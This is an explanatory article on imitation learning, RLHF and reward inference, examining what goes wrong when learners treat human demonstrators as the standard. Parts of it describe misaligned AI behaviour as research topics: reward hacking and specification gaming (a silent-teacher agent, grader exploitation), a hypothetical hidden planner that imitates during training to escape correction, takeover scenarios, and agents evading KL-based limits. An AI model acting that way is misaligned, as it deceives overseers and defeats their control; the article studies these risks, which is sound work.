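# Risks of assuming that the human demonstrator is always better than the learner

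## How machines learn from human demonstrations, and where the assumption enters

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Engineers use it when a good performance is easier to show than to define, as with driving a car or answering a question politely. The system being trained is called the learner, and the person, or sometimes another, weaker program, that supplies the records is called the demonstrator.

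Most of these methods treat the demonstrator's behavior as the standard to reach. This does little harm while the learner is less skilled than the demonstrator. Once the learner could do better, the assumption can limit it to human-level performance, or it can turn the human's mistakes into goals that the learner pursues with more skill than the human had. Which of these happens depends largely on the role a method gives the human.

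### The human as a target to copy

At any moment during a drive to work, the driver is in some state (speed, position, the colour of the light ahead) and takes some action, such as pressing the brake. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a driver's policy might be to brake at an amber light nine times in ten. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions for the whole drive, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced.

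Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* illustrates it with a car. Someone drives while sensors log the road and the controls, and a model then learns to output a steering and gear setting for each camera view. Developers of chat assistants do the same with text, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They take a model that can already continue text and train it on prompts paired with human-written replies. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

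The training score measures only agreement with the human, so a car trained to imitate a driver scores worse if it brakes earlier and more smoothly than the driver did. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) says that the imitator is not in general meant to outperform the expert, and that a suboptimal expert's errors can carry over to the learner. According to *Learning from imitation*, a model that picks up a useful pattern the human missed has to ignore it, because acting on it would make its predictions of the human's actions worse.

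### The human as evidence about a goal

A reward function gives a score to each state or action, and the return is the total of those scores over a trajectory. A commuter's reward might be −1 for every minute on the road and −1,000 for a collision, so a 22-minute drive without a collision has a return of −22. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. One of its open difficulties, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), is that somebody has to specify a reward that matches what they want.

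Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, usually so that a machine can then optimise that reward. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a person walks around a rug even though the shorter way to the goal leads across it, which is evidence that keeping off the rug is worth a few extra steps. A robot with that reward can plan a path through a room where nobody has demonstrated one. In principle, it can also find a better path than the person did, which a robot trained only to copy is not designed to do.

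The inference needs some rule connecting what people want to what they do. Early work simply assumed optimal demonstrators, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount, and later work moved to noisy rationality, also known as the Boltzmann model. In this model people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

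Here c is the chosen option, r(c) is its return, and the sum runs over every option the person had. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks options with high returns. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Suppose one route to work takes 20 minutes and another takes 22, and each minute lowers the return by 1. Under the formula, the driver takes the shorter route about 88% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1.

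To learn a reward, the machine applies the formula in reverse. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, then gives more weight to those under which the observed choices were probable.

The Boltzmann model allows for human error, but for any positive β the best option is still the most likely choice, and errors become less likely as they sacrifice more reward. The human's choices are therefore treated as noisy but reliable evidence of the goal. This brings the assumption that the human is better into a method whose appeal was that the learner need not copy the human.

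### The human as judge

People can often judge what they cannot do. A passenger who has never driven can say which of two rides was more comfortable, and a learner can fit a reward function to many such answers. Jeon and colleagues treat this as the same kind of choice as a demonstration, with a different menu. The demonstrator chooses implicitly among all the trajectories they could have produced; the judge chooses between the two on display. The usual formula for pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann model with rationality 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. (Judges can also rank whole demonstrations from worse to better, a method with a later section to itself.)

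Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chat assistants, combines copying examples with learning from human judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on written examples. Raters then compare pairs of its outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developers train the assistant to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

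A learner trained on human judgments can surpass the judge's own skill, since people can recognize better work than they can produce, but it also picks up the judge's biases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency of assistants to agree with a user's false belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the top-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not the raters behind them, so the link to raters rests on the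 paper's theorems, which show when raters' preference for replies that agree with the user produces this kind of bias in a reward model.

### Why behaviour falls short of the goal

A demonstration is suboptimal when it scores below what was achievable under the demonstrator's own goal. This can happen in at least five ways.

The simplest mistakes are slips, such as when a cook who knows the recipe reaches for the salt and gets the sugar. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistaken actions like this from mistaken plans. It compared how people and computer models inferred which of three gems an agent wanted in a maze where some gems were behind locked doors. Some agents took a few false steps and turned back, while others used up their keys early and locked themselves out for good. A model that allowed for both kinds of mistake behaved much like the human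 observers. A version that did not allow for false steps did much worse on the trajectories that contained them.

Demonstrators' bodies and equipment also limit what they can show. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked operators to steer robots with a virtual-reality controller through three tasks, one of which was carrying a plate of loose tomatoes. Unaided, the operators succeeded zero or one times in ten attempts at each task, although they knew what they wanted and could say at once what had gone wrong. When software filtered out commands likely to cause a failure, success rose to 70–90%. Results also depended on the equipment in *DexDirect* (2026), which had ten participants and five tasks. Success rates per task ranged from 0 to 0.50 with one control interface and from 0.71 to 0.96 with another. Some motions are easy for a robot but awkward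 for any person to demonstrate. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning a wrist through several full revolutions.

A learner that overlooks the limits on what a person can demonstrate will misjudge what that person wants. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) notes that much earlier work assumed the person could have shown any trajectory the robot is capable of. Under that assumption, a robot would infer that someone whose hand cannot keep a coffee cup level does not mind spilling.

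People with false beliefs act in ways that look foolish but make sense given what they believe. Someone who keeps pulling at a door marked "push", for example, still wants to get through it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model demonstrators as acting near-optimally for the world as they wrongly imagine it. In simulation and in a study with 12 users, estimating these mistaken beliefs from behaviour made it possible to infer the person's intentions more accurately.

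A person may have all the facts and still be systematically biased. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who plans a walk past a donut shop and doesn't foresee that, once close to it, she will prefer to stop. She discounts the future too steeply, so she overvalues whatever is near. An observer unaware of this bias might conclude that she set out to get donuts. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models several such biases as changes to an ideal planner. One change distorts the probability of an outcome according to how good the outcome is, and another makes the planner consider only the immediate reward. Judges have biases too. Told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, most people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank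 teller is also a bank teller.

People also settle for good enough, as when a shopper takes the first decent jar of jam. The Boltzmann model fits this case well. Jeon and colleagues derive its formula from a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

The most important question for a learner is whether the resulting errors are random, and can cancel out, or systematic, and repeat in the same direction. Slips are mostly random. Settling for good enough produces random errors if the shopper grabs a different jar each week, but systematic ones if it is always the jar at eye level. Limits, false beliefs and biases tend to produce systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that in rating data, independent deviations centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate,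 but a persistent shift remains no matter how many labels are averaged.

Every method that infers a reward contains an error model, an assumption about how behaviour departs from the goal. The most common one, noisy rationality, covers only random errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that it cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour.

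### A worked example with two options

Suppose a person chooses between A and B every day. They prefer A, which has a reward of 1, to B, which has a reward of 0, but out of habit they pick B 8 times in 10.

A behavioural cloner with enough data picks B 80% of the time. It averages 0.2 a day, exactly what the person gets.

Now give the same record to a learner that uses Boltzmann inference with rationality 1. With two options, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds:

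r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The learned reward is 1.39 higher for B than for A, but the true reward is 1 higher for A. A machine that maximises the learned reward picks B every day and averages a true reward of 0, while the person picked A on two days in ten and averaged 0.2.

If the person didn't have the habit and only had lapses of attention, picking A 6 times in 10, the inference would put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. That is well below the true gap, but the sign is correct, which is enough for an optimiser choosing between two options. It would pick A every day and do much better than the person.

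| | Habit (B 8 times in 10) | Random errors (A 6 times in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's average reward | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloner's average reward | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inferred reward gap | B ahead by 1.39 | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Optimiser's average reward | 0 | 1 |

A cloner that copies a person's habitual mistake performs as well as the person. An optimiser performs worse, because it assigns value to the mistake and then optimises for it. When the person's errors are random, the same procedure makes the optimiser perform better than the person.

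More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If it compares "B is better by 1" with "A is better by 1", then with rationality 1, each pick of B multiplies the odds in favour of B by e, and each pick of A divides them by e. Ten days of the habit give odds of e⁶, about 400 to 1, for the wrong answer, and a hundred days give e⁶⁰. Changing the rationality coefficient doesn't help, since dividing ln 4 by any positive β changes the size of B's lead but not its direction. A different error model could reverse the direction, but a person who simply likes B would leave the same record, so the choices alone can't show which explanation is right. An impossibility theorem discussed later generalises this difficulty.

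In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps RLHF from always choosing B. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a reward gap of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is the cloner, its odds are 4 to 1 for B. With λ = 1, they become 16 to 1, so the trained model chooses B 94% of the time. Halving the penalty raises B's share to about 98%.

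Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, found much the same pattern in a real language model. They took test questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and used simulated raters to produce training labels that favoured the biased answer over the correct one by 3 to 1. After standard reward learning and optimisation, the model's rate of correct answers fell from 42.4% to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. With evenly split labels, the same procedure left the rate at 47.9%. Because the raters were simulated, the result shows how training responds to a bias of this size, not how often real raters are this biased.

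## The case for keeping human behaviour as the standard

In the two-option example, the cloner did no better than the person with the bad habit, but the optimiser did worse, which is an argument for keeping human behaviour as the standard. A system that copies a mediocre person will be mediocre, but its mistakes will be about as large as the ones people already make.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the appeal of imitating humans in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano finds this guarantee unusually easy to understand, but he doubts that a real system could offer it.

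The position assumes that the human is safer than an optimiser, not that the human is more skilled. A weak chess player loses a lot of games but doesn't drug the opponent, and a machine that copied the weak player wouldn't either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) trusts the demonstrator only to avoid the particular bad outcomes of concern. Evidence that people perform a task badly therefore counts against the position only when bad performance is itself the harm, as it often is in driving but not in chess.

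### Why a good copy of a human should be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the most extreme harm, human extinction. Michael Cohen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy hosts their preprint, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. Their argument has five steps:

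1. Training pushes an imitation learner towards behaviour that nobody could tell apart from a human's, and a more advanced learner gets closer.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who did gain it would then accept human extinction.
4. A learner that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an obvious one.
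5. So an advanced imitation learner very probably won't do this.

On this argument, an imitator becomes safer as it becomes more capable, because it copies human behaviour more closely. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to be as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently competent long-term planner could well cause human extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

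Cohen and Hutter devote most of the paper to answering six arguments to the contrary. In one, drawn from the writer Gwern Branwen, a language model comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so a faithful imitation of the author can't either.

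Another argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns a hypothetical planner hidden inside the network. The planner would imitate people well during training only so that training leaves it intact, then pursue its own goal after release. According to Cohen and Hutter, the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this reply depends on the network's architecture and isn't decisive.

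The second step drew the sharpest objection. When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. There is no historical data on what people would do with that much power. Grilo answered that most people stop chasing wealth and power at some point, and that a good imitator would too. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent, given the chance. He still expects imitators to be safe, but his reason is that they will be weak. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want human extinction, so it matters whom the learner imitates.

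Barnett's distinction between ability and will matters little when a copy has only a person's abilities, but it becomes very important when the copy runs a hundred times faster than a person, or as a million copies at once. Known human limits no longer bound the harm such a system can do, because it has options that no demonstrator had. The demonstrations also contain no evidence of how a person would use those options.

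### A copy that plans better than the original

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised a different worry in his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a learner that imitates their decisions well will probably learn some kind of planning, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the human kind. It might then plan towards goals that nobody intended, and seek whatever helps achieve them.

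In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, but the learner infers a planning process with no time limit. This could happen because training tends to favour simple rules, and planning without limits is a simpler rule than planning with a person's particular limits.

Krueger also listed reasons for doubt. The human may rely on context that the learner lacks, and the learner may then arrive at something quite different. The errors in the copy may be harmless. Designers could also use only models that can't learn to plan.

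One of the comments under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed using a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the human's. If the human never takes over the AI laboratory by force, the discriminator would easily spot an imitator that did. Catching subtler schemes would require a discriminator that could also see the imitator's internal states. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal discriminator by a deadline, and was worried about the systems people would actually build in the coming decades.

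Cohen and Hutter answer Krueger by pointing to the training data. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. A model of people as unlimited planners would predict a lot of behaviour that never happened, so a learner that fits all the data should reject that model.

In another discussion, Krueger called a similar point a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. He pictured neural networks learning partly in sudden jumps. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later pick up the human limits, and it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an imitator that is already good at imitating. Both sides are reasoning from general ideas about learning rather than from experiments.

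### When the closest copy fails

Christiano accepts that the human may be poor at the task, but thinks designers can get around this by having the machine imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. His main objection to imitation is that the machine may be unable to do what the person does.

Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If we judge the robot by how often it matches the person, the best copy is a robot that always fails, because it matches 5% of the time, while a robot that always stacks slowly never matches.

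A more sophisticated measure gives the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy departs from another:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the robot's probability of doing y, and π₀(y) is the person's. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. A robot that ever stacks slowly has infinite divergence, because the person never does.

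Here the user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that designers neither have the guarantee he began with nor want it. In *Imitation and justification* he adds that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem directly. He considers going back to maximizing some score a sensible response, but he would still like to repair imitation because maximizing has its own dangers.

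### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between copying and maximizing that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes closer to always choosing the best action the human might take.

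Suppose a firm wants a system to make money on the stock market, and a human trader would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One plan would crash the market and do $1 billion of damage, but nobody has noticed this, and the system's utility function counts only profit. The human has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that plan, so the expected damage is $1 million.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the 100 most profitable plans and picks one at random. If the disastrous plan is among them, the chance of picking it rises to 1 in 100 and the expected cost to $10 million. If it isn't, the expected cost is zero. With q = 0.01, the expected cost could reach $100 million. If the disastrous plan looked the most profitable, a maximizer would choose it every time, at a cost of $1 billion.

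The general rule follows because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the human does. Its expected cost therefore can't exceed 1/q times the human's, whatever the costs are and even if the designer doesn't know about them. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

The limit is much weaker for a series of choices. If the system quantilizes each of two choices separately with q = 0.1, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as it would be if the human were choosing. A harmful sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

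In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilization's guarantee applies if designers know only that the demonstrations are acceptable on average. The guarantee then requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its stated reward. Without that limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because a few superb actions could offset some terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer might keep the terrible ones and discard the superb ones.

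Carey then tested the idea on three games, using recordings of human play and rewards that captured the real goal imperfectly. An optimiser exploited the reward in every game. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, the optimiser's robot fell over instead of travelling. The quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including Video Pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee.

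Carey points out that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of demonstrations and only approximates the distribution that the theorem describes. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Staying close to an imitator

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, which usually measures drift by KL divergence, is a more widely used compromise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under this penalty only rescales the starting model's probabilities. No reward can therefore make a reply appear if the starting model gives it zero probability.

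The measure also allows a quantilizer's restriction to be compared with a KL limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. Making an event of probability p certain requires ln(1/p) nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows a 1-in-22,000 event to become certain.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such a limit can fail because the starting model only predicts what people do. Suppose an employee would never delete the company's backups, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns this a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that deletes them 1 time in 1,000 then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the employee.

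The problem gets worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves and favours those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the record so far can be extended with an instruction to pursue maximum reward once some event occurs that has never occurred before. Both versions predict the past equally well, and each extra bit of program only halves the longer version's weight.

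If the addition took, say, 20 bits, the longer version would keep about a millionth of the original's weight. A reward-seeking agent could then wait for the new event and switch to that behaviour for a penalty of about 14 nats. If the reward is slightly wrong, as it usually is, near-maximal reward may be what the designers wanted to prevent.

More training data helps very little. The limit can loosen only as the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

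Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to simulate a student talking to a teacher. An agent played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agent learned to say nothing because mutual silence reliably earned reward. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent used most of its budget to start the silence, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89%.

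Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher as silent as the agent. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it. However, they are guessing about the training data and did not count such conversations. A silent teacher is also far from a catastrophe, and they say that current systems are too weak to test the full theory.

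Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how general the problem in Cohen and colleagues' paper is. One argued that a system able to judge reward in an unfamiliar situation can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be there. Another replied that reward generalises better than behaviour, since curing malaria deserves a high reward even if some of the steps are ones no person would take. If the second commenter is right, keeping the learner close to human behaviour will rule out some good steps along with the bad ones.

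Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three models put the chance that the employee deletes the backups at 20%, 5% and 0%, and the chance that the employee leaves them alone at 80%, 95% and 100%. The cautious imitator gives deletion 0% and leaving them alone 80%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a human for help.

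One proposed imitator keeps a set of possible models of the human and asks for help less often over time. If the true model is in that set, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the human. However, nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and its designers expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance.

The 2025 version of Cohen and colleagues' paper still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-limited, which is no longer accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers, including the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, leave out the KL penalty.

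Recent experiments show that strictly limiting how far a model can move from a reference policy can block real improvement as well as exploits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a limit learned to exploit its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong KL penalty cut this to zero but also kept accuracy within 3 points of its level before training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested limits on distance from a known safe policy and often found no setting that blocked the exploits without also blocking real improvement.

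*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar replies. In its tests, policies trained on this reward did better without a KL limit than with one. This approach relies on the learned reward for safety, rather than on staying close to what a person would do.

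## The case for learning what the demonstrator meant, from ranked demonstrations

A learner that stays close to human behaviour also tends to repeat human mistakes. The alternative is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do, and then do it better than the demonstrator could.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was supposed to let a machine learn what the demonstrator meant. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue that it usually fails because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look close to optimal. If the demonstrations are poor, a machine that optimises such a reward will perform poorly too. They propose collecting several demonstrations, ranking them from worst to best, and looking for a reward function that explains the ranking.

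Suppose a beginner drives three laps of a go-kart track in 90, 80 and 70 seconds. If we infer a reward by assuming the beginner drives about as well as possible, laps of 70 to 90 seconds must score close to the maximum. If we instead infer it from the ranking of the laps, from slowest to fastest, the reward only has to rise as the time falls. It can keep rising below 70 seconds, so a machine that maximises it will try for 60.

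A ranking also excludes some useless reward functions. If every state has a reward of zero, every demonstration is optimal, so that reward fits any set of unranked demonstrations. But it can't fit a ranking that places one demonstration above another.

### How T-REX works

Brown and colleagues call their method Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. It has five steps:

1. Someone ranks the trajectories from worst to best. Twelve trajectories give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.
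2. The program picks a pair at random and cuts a snippet of the same length from each trajectory. The snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory counts as the better one.
3. A neural network gives a reward to every state in each snippet, and the program adds these up into a predicted return.
4. A loss function measures how badly the two predicted returns fit the ranking, and training adjusts the network to lower the loss.
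5. After thousands of such pairs, the reward function is complete, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to maximise it.

The loss in step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If R(worse) and R(better) are the predicted returns of the two snippets, then

P = exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(worse)) + exp(R(better)))

loss = −ln P

P is the network's probability that the ranking is right. Suppose the network gives the worse snippet a return of 3 and the better one a return of 5. Then P = e⁵/(e³ + e⁵), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the returns were swapped, P would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13, so training changes the network mostly through the pairs it scores in the wrong order.

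The loss depends only on the gap between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 105 would give the same 0.13. The network therefore learns only that the best demonstration is better than the others, not that it is good in any absolute sense, so the best demonstration doesn't act as a ceiling.

Brown and colleagues used snippets because 66 pairs are too few to train a neural network. For most of their video games, they cut 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some pairs are labelled wrongly, since a good game can contain a bad stretch. Brown and colleagues also required the better snippet to start no earlier in its game than the worse one. Without this rule, the opening seconds of a good game, when nothing has happened yet, could count as better than the end of a bad game in which the player has already cleared half the screen. The rule improved results, probably in part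 because it favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

T-REX works without a record of which buttons the demonstrator pressed. The network's only input is the screen, and Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't rely on them.

### The 2019 results

The main test used eight Atari video games. The demonstrators were game-playing programs rather than people, saved at successive points early in their training. For each game, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 demonstrations by their true scores.

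T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 against 32, and in the racing game Enduro 587 against 84. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration had scored 13,235. (A later section looks at why Hero, Pong and Q*bert came out as they did.)

Two methods that imitate the demonstrator did much worse. A form of behavioural cloning that learns from the screen alone scored below the average demonstration in every game. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a discriminator can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, although it had better demonstrations.

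These scores slightly overstate T-REX's performance, because Brown and colleagues trained it three times on each game and reported the best of the three. T-REX's demonstrators were also easy to beat. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method that combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training. That method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. The earlier method scored 1,200 in Enduro, about twice as much as T-REX, and won at Pong, where T-REX lost narrowly.

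Tests on simulated robots, whose goal was to run as far as possible, gave similarly mixed results. With a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, the best of the weakest set of demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. These demonstrators crawled, and T-REX learned to crawl faster rather than run. With the strongest set, T-REX raised the distance from 89.9 to 143.4, while a program trained on the true reward reached 199. With a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX covered only 7.3, although the best demonstration it saw covered 54.6.

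### Human players and human judges

In all these tests the ranking was perfect because it came from the true score, but someone who has the true score could train on it directly. Brown and colleagues ran four further tests closer to how people might use the method.

For five Atari games, the demonstrations came from novice human players instead of programs, and were still ranked by true score. T-REX outscored the best human demonstration in three: Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in Ms. Pac-Man (551 against 1,360) and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Both games require the player to navigate a maze while pursuing several objectives.

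Brown and colleagues then returned to the program-made demonstrations and had people rank them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read a short description of each game, watched two recordings side by side and picked the better performance. Each pair was judged six times and labelled by majority vote, and the researchers discarded ties and pairs where the majority was unsure. Their summary says the remaining labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although their detailed results give 59% for Enduro. T-REX trained on these labels beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

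| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

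The accuracy of the labels alone doesn't predict whether the learner will beat the demonstrator. Labels that were 63% correct were enough for Beam Rider, but 80% was not enough for Pong. Some of this may be luck, since each score is again the best of three runs. Which pairs the judges got wrong may also matter more than how many.

In a more controlled test on the simulated robot Hopper, Brown and colleagues started from the correct ranking and swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. But these errors are mild, because they are random and swapping neighbours mostly confuses demonstrations of similar quality. The test doesn't cover a judge who consistently prefers the wrong thing.

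In the last test, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, using the order in which the demonstrating program had produced them while it was learning. They assumed that later attempts are better. For HalfCheetah this worked about as well as the true ranking, and the learner travelled a distance of 51.4 after training on the weakest demonstrations and 154.7 after training on the strongest. The assumption suits a program in training better than it suits a person repeating a habit, such as a commuter who has driven the same slow route for ten years.

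### From acting well to ranking well

In the two-option example, an optimiser picked B every day because it learned from a person's bad habit. A ranking could have prevented this. If the person is asked which days went better and puts the A days first, a learner that fits a reward to that ranking will give A the higher reward and pick it every day.

T-REX still treats the human as the standard, but it assumes that people rank demonstrations well rather than that they act well. If they rank badly, it learns their mistakes. If A is better but a judge usually ranks B above it, more labels only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, as more days of the habit did.

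This assumption is much safer for some kinds of human error than for others. Slips and physical limits make people perform worse, but don't impair their judgement of the result afterwards. The operators who couldn't steer a robot carrying loose tomatoes, for example, could say at once what had gone wrong. False beliefs and biases can affect both performance and judgement. A commuter who wrongly believes that the motorway is quicker will take it and may also rank it first.

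People's rankings can be very poor even on simple-looking tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The comparisons contradicted the benchmark's true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, so a coin toss would have been more accurate. The judges may have cared about something the benchmark doesn't score, such as smooth movement, but a learner trained on their labels would still do badly on the benchmark.

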